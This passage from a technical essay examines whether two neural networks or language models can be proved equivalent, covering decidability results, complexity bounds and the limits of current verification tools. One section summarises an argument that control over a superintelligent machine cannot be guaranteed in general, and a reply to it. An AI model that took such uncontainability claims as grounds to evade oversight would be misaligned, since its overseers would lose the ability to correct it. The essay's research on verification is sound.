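Step 3 works only if T can contain any program M. Dantsin and Wolpert state this requirement for any model of computation. One algorithm must translate every device of the model into a Turing machine that computes the same function, and another must translate every Turing machine into an equivalent device. The second translation matters here because it means that the devices can compute every computable function.

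### Why a feed-forward network fails the premise

A Turing machine can simulate any ReLU network with rational weights, but not every Turing machine can be translated into a feed-forward network, because such a network evaluates each layer once and then stops. No feed-forward network can therefore behave like u or serve as T, which may have to run M forever.

There are also many functions defined for every input that no ReLU network can compute. For example, a one-line program can output 1 for odd whole numbers and 0 for even ones. The output of a ReLU network that did this for all whole numbers would have to rise and fall infinitely many times, but its slope can change at only finitely many points.

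A finite network cannot express every computable function, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it, but proving that equivalence is decidable still requires a separate argument. Context-free grammars, which describe the syntax of programming languages, have the same limit, yet no algorithm can decide whether any two of them generate the same strings.

For ReLU networks, trying every activation pattern and solving linear programs for each is already an algorithm. Bollig gives a more general argument by writing equivalence as a sentence of linear real arithmetic. This logic has variables for real numbers, which one may add, multiply by fixed fractions and compare, and it has the words "not", "or" and "there is". It cannot multiply two variables. Top-1 equivalence on a region X becomes

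for all x, y and y′: if x is in X, f(x) = y and g(x) = y′, then argmax y = argmax y′

Each statement such as f(x) = y expands into the same linear equations and either-or conditions that an SMT solver receives.

Bollig then shows how to decide whether any given sentence of this logic is true. He writes each real number as an endless string of binary digits, so that 6.5 is 110.1000… or, equally, 110.0111…. A sentence with several variables has several such strings side by side. A Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads endless strings, can check whether one string is the sum of two others, because it has to store only the carry. Bollig handles "or" by combining two automata, "not" by building an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the old one rejects, and "there is an x" by deleting the string for x. Once no variables are left, the sentence is true if the final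 automaton accepts anything, which is easy to check.

This argument holds even when the region X is the entire input space, so infinitely many inputs do not make a problem undecidable. Tarski proved that the logic stays decidable even if it allows products of variables, which covers networks with polynomial activation functions.

### Listing every input

On an actual computer, the inputs are finite in number. An image with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels has 256^784 possible versions, or about 10^1888. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a bounded context of 1,000, the number of full-length sequences is

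50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699

Shorter sequences add about one part in 50,000 to the total. If the arithmetic is deterministic, one could in principle run both models on every sequence and compare the results. This would settle equivalence for any architecture and activation function, because a function with finitely many inputs can be written as a finite table.

It also settles questions about text of unlimited length, provided the model's input is limited to the last 1,000 tokens and it always picks the most likely next one. There are at most about 10^4699 different contexts, so one must eventually recur, and the output repeats from then on.

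"Decidable" means only that an algorithm exists, and none of this gives a usable one. A context of a million tokens would raise the number of possible inputs to about 10^4,700,000, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

### Exact softmax and tanh

The argument from linear arithmetic does not work for networks that compute softmax, sigmoid or tanh exactly on real inputs, because these functions contain exponentials. A verifier can often ignore a softmax in the final layer, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use softmax in their inner layers.

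In 2023, Isac and other researchers linked the decidability of such questions to Tarski's open problem of whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every sentence about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Bollig's version of the theorem covers networks with the activation functions ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(1 + max(0, x)). One algorithm translates every sentence about such networks into one about real numbers with these three operations, for example by replacing y = sigmoid(z) with y(1 + e^z) = e^z. Another algorithm translates in the opposite direction. The truth of all sentences about the networks is therefore decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's problem is yes.

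The translation back to networks has to build a logarithm from the activation functions. For r between 0 and 1, it uses the identity

sigmoid⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r) = ln r

The first term is ln r − ln(1 − r), and the second subtracts ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r), so everything except ln r cancels. Swapping input and output turns the logarithm into an exponential, and adding logarithms gives multiplication.

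This theorem does not show that comparing two tanh networks is as hard as Tarski's problem. It concerns every sentence the logic can express, and equivalence is only one kind of sentence. The translation back also needs three of the activation functions together. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the exponential theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes the hypotheses behind such results as contested.

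Allowing a small tolerance ε avoids the difficulty. On a bounded box, one can compute a limit on how steeply a tanh network's output changes, so running both networks on a fine enough grid gives their largest difference to any desired precision. If that difference is above or below ε, enough precision will show which. As with repeated splitting, the method may never finish if the difference is exactly ε. Testing exact equivalence means setting ε to 0, so this problem arises whenever the two networks are equal.

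Bournez and colleagues use a similar tolerance for single networks. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of a target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and many other smooth activation functions, even if no layer has more than six neurons. The open problem therefore affects only exact questions about idealised networks.

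### Storing a tape in one number

The formal definition of a language model has no context limit. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that gives probabilities for the next symbol after every possible string. Such a model may also generate symbols forever. In one example, a coin that shows heads on the first toss shows heads forever, so half of the probability goes to an endless sequence. Because inputs can be any length, we can't check equivalence by listing them all. The proof of Rice's theorem also needs runs that never end, which this definition allows.

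A recurrent network can read such strings because it applies the same layer at every step, to the next symbol and its own previous hidden state. If the hidden state has a fixed number of bits, equivalence is still decidable. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. The time needed to compare two deterministic automata grows only polynomially with their number of states, but 512 hidden values of 16 bits give about 10^2466 states.

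If the hidden values can be arbitrary fractions, a single one can store an unlimited tape. Bournez and colleagues trace the technique to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. It writes the tape's bits as digits in base 4, with 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become the digits 3, 1, 3:

x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

If the first digit is 1, x is at most 1/2, and if it is 3, x is at least 3/4. Because of this gap, two ReLUs can read the first bit:

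b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

Here the first bit, b, is 1. The network can remove it by computing 4x − 2b − 1, which gives 0.4375, the code for 0, 1. It can put a new bit c in front by computing (x + 2c + 1)/4. With one such number for the tape to the left of the machine's position, another for the tape to the right, and some neurons for the machine's program, the network can simulate any Turing machine and so meets the premise of Rice's theorem.

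In 2018, Chen and others proved that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent language models with one layer of ReLUs, rational weights and a softmax that assigns a probability to each string.

Dantsin and Wolpert prove that Rice's theorem itself holds for what they call RNN machines. These machines have infinitely many registers, instructions for adding vectors, multiplying by matrices and applying ReLU, and ordinary instructions for counting up, counting down and jumping. The proof uses the ordinary instructions to show that the machines can compute any computable function. The result therefore shows that a general-purpose computer remains one when it gains neural operations. It is less informative about a trained recurrent network, which has a fixed number of hidden values and no such instructions.

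### Feeding a network its own output

Bournez and colleagues need even less, only one ReLU network that takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four numbers in the same range. Each output becomes the next input, and the network receives no other input. For every Turing machine, they construct such a network, with at most four neurons in each layer, that simulates the machine when applied repeatedly.

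The main difficulty was that the input region is a box of starting points, which includes numbers with digits other than the 1 and 3 used in valid codes. These numbers don't represent any tape, but they might still reach the target region. A continuous function cannot convert them all into useful codes, because any continuous map from a box into the set of valid codes is constant. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag, which rises above 0 once the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0.

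How hard it is to decide whether the system enters a target region depends on the time limit. With a limit of T steps, one can replace the loop with T copies of the network in a row, which form an ordinary feed-forward network. If T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the question is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, 30 digits can describe a billion steps, and the question becomes NEXP-complete. (NEXP is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time.) NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Without a time limit, the question is undecidable.

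These results concern reachability, but equivalence is undecidable too. Suppose the network starts from a single point that encodes a machine M and its input. One system outputs 1 after each simulated step that leaves M in its halting state and 0 after every other step. A second system always outputs 0. The two systems agree forever if and only if M never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether such systems are equivalent, even for one known starting point.

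### Transformers on inputs of any length

Transformers move information between positions in the text through attention, not through a hidden state passed from one token to the next. At each position, the network scores the other positions and draws information from them. Softmax attention takes a weighted average over many positions. Unique hard attention uses only the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost.

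Bergsträßer and colleagues studied hard-attention transformers that accept or reject strings of any length. They proved that deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Equivalence is therefore decidable for these transformers, but provably not in polynomial time.

The proof begins with a simpler question, whether a transformer accepts any string. It uses a tiling problem in which a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows must be filled with square tiles from a given set, so that touching edges have the same colour. Deciding whether this is possible is EXPSPACE-complete, because each row can represent the contents of a machine's 2^N memory cells at one moment, and the colours can force each row to follow from the one below.

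A string can describe such a grid tile by tile. With N = 4, it begins

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c #

where the binary numbers count the columns and the letters stand for tiles. At each # sign, the transformer compares the current tile with its neighbours. To find the neighbour on the left, it attends to the previous # sign. To find the neighbour below, it attends to the most recent # sign with the same column number, by giving each position a score that counts matching bits. The numbers have only N bits, so a transformer whose size grows polynomially with N can check a grid with 2^N columns. It accepts some string exactly if a valid filling exists. An algorithm for equivalence would decide this too, by comparing the transformer with one that rejects everything.

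Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough by translating a transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences with operators such as "since" and "until". Hard attention copies values instead of averaging them, so the numbers inside the transformer never need more than polynomially many bits. The formula can therefore cover all possible values and is at most exponentially long. An earlier result shows that memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough to decide whether some string satisfies it. To check equivalence, one can combine the formulas of two transformers into one that is true when exactly one of them accepts.

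The same construction shows that tests on short strings can miss a difference between two transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a series of transformers whose size grows polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, or about 10^308 for n = 10. On all shorter strings, each transformer behaves like one that rejects everything.

A bounded context rules out such cases. If the transformer reads at most L tokens, any input on which the two models disagree is at most L tokens long, and running both models on it confirms the disagreement. This puts equivalence back in coNP, as long as the size of the problem grows with L itself and not just with the number of digits in L. Deployed models have bounded contexts, so the EXPSPACE result overstates how hard it is to check their equivalence.

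With softmax attention and unlimited precision, equivalence of transformers on inputs of any length becomes undecidable. *The counting power of transformers* (Sälzer and others, 2026), cited by Bergsträßer and colleagues, proves this for transformers without information about token positions. A transformer can count by taking averages. In a string of n tokens, the share that are the letter "a" is a multiple of 1/n, and telling these multiples apart takes more bits as n grows. With enough precision, a transformer can test whether the numbers of different letters solve a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one string.

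Whether equivalence is decidable thus depends on both the length of the input and the precision of the numbers:

| | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded input | decidable by listing | decidable for ReLU networks, open for exact softmax and tanh |
| Input of any length | decidable for recurrent networks and hard-attention transformers | undecidable for recurrent networks and softmax transformers |

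### Modelling AI systems as Turing machines

Alfonseca and colleagues applied computability theory directly to AI systems in 2021. They argued that humans cannot, in general, guarantee control over a superintelligent machine, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Their argument resembles step 3 of the proof above. A machine that runs an arbitrary program and then does harm will reach the harmful step only if the program halts, so anyone who could always tell whether such a machine is harmful could also tell whether the program halts.

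Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees with part of this conclusion. He gives his own formal definition of traits such as being moral or contained, and concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has them. But he too models machines as Turing machines, on the grounds that AI systems are physical devices and physical devices can probably compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot.

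That reason supports only one of the two conditions of Rice's theorem. The other is that the devices can compute everything a Turing machine can. Fox argues that they can, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any program. However, the person may need unlimited paper and time, which no deployed model has. A model with fixed weights, fixed precision and a bounded context is finite, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

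One objection is that this reply would also make the halting problem irrelevant to laptops, which are finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 2^(10^11) possible states, and programmers still regard the halting problem as relevant to their work because no one could ever examine that many. On this view, the Turing machine is a better guide to what is feasible than the fact that the laptop is finite.

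The objection is strong for systems that run in a loop, but weak for a single pass through a network. A loop can run for exponentially many steps in the size of its memory, so even confirming that two systems disagree on an input may take too long. Because a single pass has a fixed number of steps, running both networks on an input quickly confirms any disagreement there, which keeps equivalence in coNP.

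The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program, so it may still be possible to prove that two particular programs are equivalent. Dantsin and Wolpert make the same point about their own theorem, noting that engineers have built verified software despite general undecidability.

### External memory and tools

Equivalence becomes undecidable when a model can save files, read them again and run code, provided its storage can grow without limit. Each call to the model is still a finite computation, but the files can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, and the model's output determines what is written next. The combined system can therefore compute anything computable. For example, suppose one agent has instructions to run a program M and report when it finishes, while another never reports anything. The two agents behave the same if and only if M never halts.

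Limiting the storage makes the question decidable again, at least if the tools are predictable, but it may still be very hard. Deciding whether a machine with a fixed amount of memory ever halts is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory). Web search results and messages from people do not depend on the agent alone, so a definition of equivalence has to specify which of them the proof should cover.

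Proving that the models agree on single calls avoids all of this. Suppose two agents differ only in which model they use, and the two models give exactly the same output for every context they can receive. Both agents take the same first action. If the tool returns the same result to both, they face the same context and take the same second action, and so on. The agents therefore behave alike for any sequence of tool results, however large their memory is. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the agents might never encounter the contexts on which their models differ. The agreement must also be exact, because if the scores only stay within ε of each other, a single token can differ and lead the agents to take different actions from then on.

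### Rice's theorem for circuits

A Boolean circuit combines n input bits using operations such as "and", "or" and "not" to produce a single bit. Like a feed-forward network, it always stops. Rice's theorem would be false for circuits if "undecidable" were simply replaced with "computationally hard". For example, whether a circuit outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0 is a nontrivial property of the function it computes, but running the circuit once on that input decides it. The corresponding question for Turing machines is undecidable because the run may never end.

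Hemaspaandra and Rothe report that Borchert and Stephan found a version of Rice's theorem that does hold for circuits. It covers properties that depend only on how many of the 2^n inputs make the circuit output 1. Such a counting property is a set A of whole numbers, and the problem is to decide whether a given circuit's count belongs to A. This problem is computationally hard for every A except the empty set and the set of all whole numbers.

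Equivalence is a counting property. Two circuits can be combined into one that outputs 1 exactly where they disagree, and they are equivalent if the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is 0. The set A of accepted counts therefore contains only 0. Deciding any counting property is coNP-hard if A is finite and not empty, so asking whether the circuits disagree on at most five inputs is no easier in the worst case. If A is missing some numbers, but only finitely many, the problem is NP-hard instead.

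When both A and its complement are infinite, as with the even numbers, the general result is weaker. Borchert and Stephan showed that every nontrivial counting property is at least as hard as the problems in UP, which are the NP problems where each "yes" answer has exactly one piece of evidence. Whether all problems in UP have fast algorithms is closely tied to whether one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the bound to NP problems where each "yes" answer has at most k pieces of evidence, for any fixed k. They also showed that the bound cannot be raised to a larger class, SPP, for every counting property unless an unlikely relation between complexity classes holds.

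These results also hold for ReLU networks with binary inputs, because neurons can compute the logical operations in a circuit. For bits a and b, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), so a network of about the same size as the circuit can compute the same function. Any yes-or-no question about how many binary inputs a network maps to 1 is therefore at least as hard as the problems in UP, unless the answer is the same for every count.

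## How far equivalence checkers are from language models

An algorithm that decides whether two language models are equivalent exists in principle, but today's verifiers have answered this question only for networks that are hundreds of thousands of times smaller. (Proofs that rewrite one network's operations into the other's reach much larger models, but they suit cases where an engineer has rearranged a computation without meaning to change its result.)

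### Sizes side by side

QEBVerif has proved that a digit-recognition network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights closely matches its eight-bit copy, but only on some small input regions. This is one of the largest pairs for which a tool has proved a close match. Z3 has verified a slightly larger network, but only against an exact copy of itself.

Verifiers for single networks work on larger networks than equivalence checkers do. The largest network that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest in the previous year's competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight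 language model from October 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
| Digit network with an eight-bit copy | 4 million | 784 numbers |
| Largest "two-level lattice" network in VNN-COMP | 67 million | 2 numbers |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 numbers |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | a list of tokens |

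Mistral Large 4 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and 250,000 times as many as the digit network. Proofs about the floating-point code that actually runs cover even smaller networks. The largest network in the test suite of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) has 170,000 parameters.

Equivalence has barely featured in the competition, partly because its old file format could not describe two networks at once, which the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can do. One set of 50 questions, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", exists only in the new format. Judging by its name, it seems to compare networks that compute the same function, but the organisers have not yet published a description.

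### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The lattice networks in the table have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces and check each one. Most of their weights are also 0. By contrast, one VNN-COMP benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas in networks with only 100 to 35,000 parameters, but each network has up to 100 inputs and is as hard to verify as its formula is to solve.

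The number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of weights. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, demonstrates this by rewriting a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It does so by making stable neurons unstable. For example, suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and passes z on unchanged, but so does this expression:

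ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

Both new neurons are unstable. A zonotope tool that encloses each one separately now computes z plus or minus 0.5, whereas before it had no error. The proof is harder even though the function and the region are the same.

How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of both competitions, on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions. For one type of network, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the questions when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. It timed out on 1.3% for a version trained to withstand larger changes, even though each value could change by up to 8/255. This was presumably because the stronger training left fewer cases in doubt, but it also reduced the network's accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%.

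Language models do badly on all of these measures. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the number of neurons a verifier must track grows with the length of the prompt. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden neurons each. That makes about 37,000 neurons per token and 37 million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Its neurons also use a smooth, curved variant of ReLU, so a verifier has to approximate nearly all of them.

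### Bounding a product of two unknowns

Language models have hidden neurons, as ReLU networks do, but they also have attention heads. In an attention head, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all computed from the layer's input. The head scores one token against another by multiplying the entries of the first token's query by those of the second token's key and adding the results. A ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights, but the query and key both depend on the prompt, so their product is not linear, even on small pieces of the input space.

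Shi and colleagues worked out linear bounds for such products in 2020, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) refine them in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Let q be one entry of a query, between q_L and q_U, and let k be one entry of a key, between k_L and k_U. Then q − q_L and k_U − k are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives an upper bound that is linear in q and k:

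qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

If both entries range from −1 to 1, the bound is qk ≤ q − k + 1. It is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1.

The same argument with q_U − q and k − k_L gives a second bound, qk ≤ k − q + 1, which is exact at that corner. Taking the smaller of the two bounds reduces the maximum error from 4 to 1. However, the smaller of two linear functions is not linear, and if a verifier carried both bounds through every later operation, the number of cases would grow exponentially.

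Liu and colleagues write the smaller bound with a ReLU. For any a and b, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so the combined bound is

qk ≤ q − k + 1 − ReLU(2q − 2k)

Verifiers already have good methods for enclosing a ReLU between linear functions. For any λ from 0 to 1, ReLU(z) is at least λz, and substituting λz for ReLU(z) gives a weighted mixture of the two bounds. The mixture is the 2020 bound when λ = 0, the second bound when λ = 1, and the constant 1 when λ = 1/2. The tool either picks a bound by a simple rule or searches for a good mixture with the kind of optimiser used in training. On 1,400 robustness questions about ten sentiment classifiers, the search took longer but gave clearly more precise results on most questions.

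A single linear bound on the product of q and k can be wrong by as much as the width of q's range times the width of k's. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter, which makes very small input regions attractive. But on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attention heads of GPT-2 small compute about 4.6 billion products that need bounds just to obtain the scores. The heads then multiply the resulting attention weights by the entries of the value vectors, which also vary, so those products need bounds too.

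### Softmax and normalization

Between these two multiplications, softmax turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The weights always add to 1, so they depend on one another, and a verifier that ignores this can allow combinations of weights that cannot occur.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.063 and 0.787. The head's output is a weighted average of the three values, so it cannot exceed 3. The computed upper limit depends on how much the verifier takes into account:

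| What the verifier uses | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on each weight | 3.15 |
| The same limits, and the weights add up to 1 | 2.51 |
| The exact softmax formula | 2.47 |

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) makes the third practical. It proves that the maximum always occurs where every score is at its upper or lower limit. With n tokens there are 2^n such combinations, but sorting the tokens by value leaves only about n that could give the maximum. In the example, the maximum comes from giving the token with value 3 its highest score and the others their lowest.

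They also prove that no sound method that uses only the range of each score can do better. A better method would have to use the fact that the scores and the values they are combined with depend on the same input. Their experiments use small attention models for images.

Normalization adds another division. At each token, a typical transformer subtracts the mean of the layer's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which also varies with the prompt. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP instead use batch normalization, which is linear after training because its constants are fixed.

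Normalization does stop the error from growing indefinitely. Before the final rescaling, the d entries have a mean of 0 and their squares add up to at most d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size. Zhang and colleagues use this limit, which holds however poor the earlier bounds were. For GPT-2 small, d is 768 and the limit is about 27.7, but a typical entry has a size of about 1, so a verifier that has to fall back on this limit retains almost no information about the prompt.

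### What the existing transformer proofs cover

Ordinary verifiers expect inputs that vary continuously, whereas a prompt is a list of discrete tokens. The model converts each token to a vector, its embedding, and most studies draw a small box around the embeddings of one chosen prompt. These are some of the models that researchers have analysed in this way, with the vision transformers for comparison:

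| Model | Parameters | Layers | Size of each layer | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2 or 3 | 3 attention heads | each colour value by 1/255 |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 2 | width 128 | small shifts of all embeddings |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | width 768 | small shifts of all embeddings |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | width 1,024 | small shifts of all embeddings |

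The last three rows come from Zhang and colleagues. Their sets can contain products of variables, so multiplying queries and keys in BERT-tiny's first layer adds no error. But the number of terms multiplies with every such step, so the sets become impractical to compute after one layer. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything up to that point with a linear function, based on the slopes at the original prompt, and add a remainder for the curvature.

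They estimate that remainder by sampling and multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety, which does not guarantee that it covers the worst case. They also derive a rigorous formula, but in a test on a small four-layer model it gave a remainder at least 75 times the sampled estimate, and a strict proof would have to allow for that larger value. An extensive search found no counterexample to their results in 450 trials, so the results may well be true. But because they only estimate the remainder, their results beyond the first layer are not proofs in the sense used for ReLU networks.

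The permitted change is also very small. These experiments usually allow shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with a different token, so the box contains exactly one real prompt. Running the model once on that prompt gives the same information about how it treats actual text. The reported figures also imply that the prompts were only eight tokens long. On GPT-2 medium, the method took about 45 minutes per prompt and certified 41.1% of cases, while the search for violations found none in 90.9%.

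Zhang and colleagues also built regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence, to include real alternative wordings. They tested whether two heads in BERT-tiny's first layer each keep attending most to the same token. Both heads passed every test on the small boxes. On the paraphrase regions, one passed 43 to 57% of the time and the other 0 to 57%.

Another way to handle text is to leave the language model out of the proof. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP, a language model converts sentences and their paraphrases to embeddings, and a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons classifies them. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box that contains the embeddings of all those paraphrases. The proof does not cover any other paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box.

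All of these studies are about the robustness of a single model. An equivalence proof would have to cover two models going through the same steps, on prompts not chosen in advance.

### Small differences over a long text

For language models, the natural definition of equivalence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible next token. For a given prompt, the total variation distance between the models is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the models assign to the same set of tokens. Two models are equivalent within δ if this distance is at most δ for every prompt of up to L tokens.

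This guarantee concerns one token, but users read whole texts, and each generated token becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose both models write a text with shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same token as often as possible. As long as their texts agree so far, they choose the same next token with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They therefore write the same T tokens with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^T, and the distance between their distributions over whole texts is at most

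1 − (1 − δ)^T

With δ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.10 for 100 tokens, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.99995 for 10,000. So the probability that a 1,000-token text contains a dangerous instruction, for example, could differ by up to 0.63 between the two models.

No better general bound exists. Suppose one model always writes "A", and the other writes "A" with probability 0.999 and "B" otherwise. The second model writes 1,000 A's in a row only 37% of the time. Real models may differ much less over long texts, because many differences affect only the choice between synonyms, but a proof of per-token equivalence does not establish this. Keeping the distance below 0.01 over 1,000 tokens would require a δ of about 0.00001.

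Even δ = 0.001 is a strict requirement for today's tools. If every score before the final softmax changes by less than ε, the distance between the two distributions is less than tanh(ε/2), so a verifier that bounds scores would have to prove a bound of ε = 0.002. VeryDiff's tests on digit networks used ε = 1. The number format can make the requirement even stricter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if both models store their scores in this format, scores of that size must be identical to differ by less than 0.002.

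Top-1 equivalence avoids the accumulation. If two models have the same most likely token for every prompt, and both always output that token, they produce the same text at any length. But as with smaller classifiers, bounds on the difference between the models rarely prove top-1 equivalence.

### Close copies and models trained afresh

The prospects are better when one model is a close copy of the other, as after light fine-tuning, pruning or quantization. These are the pairs for which Teuber and colleagues recommend differential verification, and its algebra carries over to attention. Let q and k be entries in the original, and q′ and k′ the corresponding entries in the copy. Then

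qk − q′k′ = k(q − q′) + q′(k − k′)

If all four entries lie between −1 and 1, and corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01, the two products differ by at most 0.02. Bounding each product separately would only show that they differ by at most 2.

For a model trained from scratch, q − q′ can be as large as q, so using the formula has no advantage. Such models may also have different vocabularies, in which case their distributions cover different sets of tokens. Even models that compute the same function can have different queries and keys in their attention layers. Doubling every entry of the queries and halving every entry of the keys leaves all attention scores unchanged, but a tool that compares the entries in pairs would find large differences throughout.

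These methods work only when the two networks are very close. Engineers often store the weights of language models in four bits, and QEBVerif's difference bounds failed at that precision even on a small collision-avoidance network. For a language model, the bounds would also have to stay tight through many more layers.

A fine-tuned model is also usually not equivalent to the original on every prompt, because fine-tuning is meant to change some of the answers. It would be useful to prove that nothing changed outside the intended topic. That would first require defining the topic as a set of prompts, and no one knows how to do that for ordinary language.

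### Using an explanation of the model to shorten the proof

General-purpose verifiers have no information about what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, might provide it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that read K numbers and return the largest.

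The most direct way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 different numbers and K = 4, there are 16.8 million lists. If the model works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it, a proof could instead check how much more strongly the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, bound the effect of everything this explanation leaves out, and derive a lower bound on the accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound is still valid if the explanation is wrong, but it is weak.

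Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Once the explanation has accounted for the main pattern in the weights, the remainder looks like noise. Much of this noise may cancel when the model runs, but a short proof cannot check every combination, so it must assume that all the noise pushes in the worst direction. These allowances add up from one step to the next.

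*Evaluating Explanations* lists further work with this method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. All such proofs bound a model's average accuracy on a task with known answers. These bounds imply some agreement between models. If one model is right on at least 98% of inputs and another on at least 97%, and each input has a single right answer, they agree on at least 95%. But the bounds don't identify the inputs on which the models may disagree, and they require a definition of the right answer, which equivalence checking is meant to avoid. A version for equivalence would only have to explain how the copy differs from the original, which might be much easier than explaining a whole language model.

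### Whether better tools could close the gap

The most striking evidence for optimism is Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. An older verifier from Stony Brook, nnenum, solved 1,378, although it ran without a graphics processor.

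If AI systems can write verifiers, they may also be able to write proofs, which a small separate program could check. One long-term goal of the competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require proofs for "no counterexample" answers. An AI system could also search for the explanations that compact proofs need. Finding these took researchers a lot of manual work even for a model that finds the largest of a few numbers. Liu and colleagues argue more modestly that expressing attention with ReLUs makes it possible to apply methods that researchers have refined for years.

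But Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it matched the best existing tool on networks of the same size. It shows that AI can speed up the engineering, but not that AI can make verification tractable for a trillion parameters. Computing time is another bottleneck. Kaulen argues that the time needed for complete verification is already holding back research on robust image classifiers, whose networks are tiny compared with language models.

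The theoretical objections apply to AI systems too. Bergsträßer and colleagues call equivalence of transformers provably intractable for prompts of unlimited length, and even with a bounded context, some equivalent pairs probably have no short proof. The noise that Gross and colleagues describe is a more practical concern, because it affects ordinary trained models as well as specially constructed ones. If much of what distinguishes a model from its copy has no simple structure, a better explanation will not shorten the proof by much.

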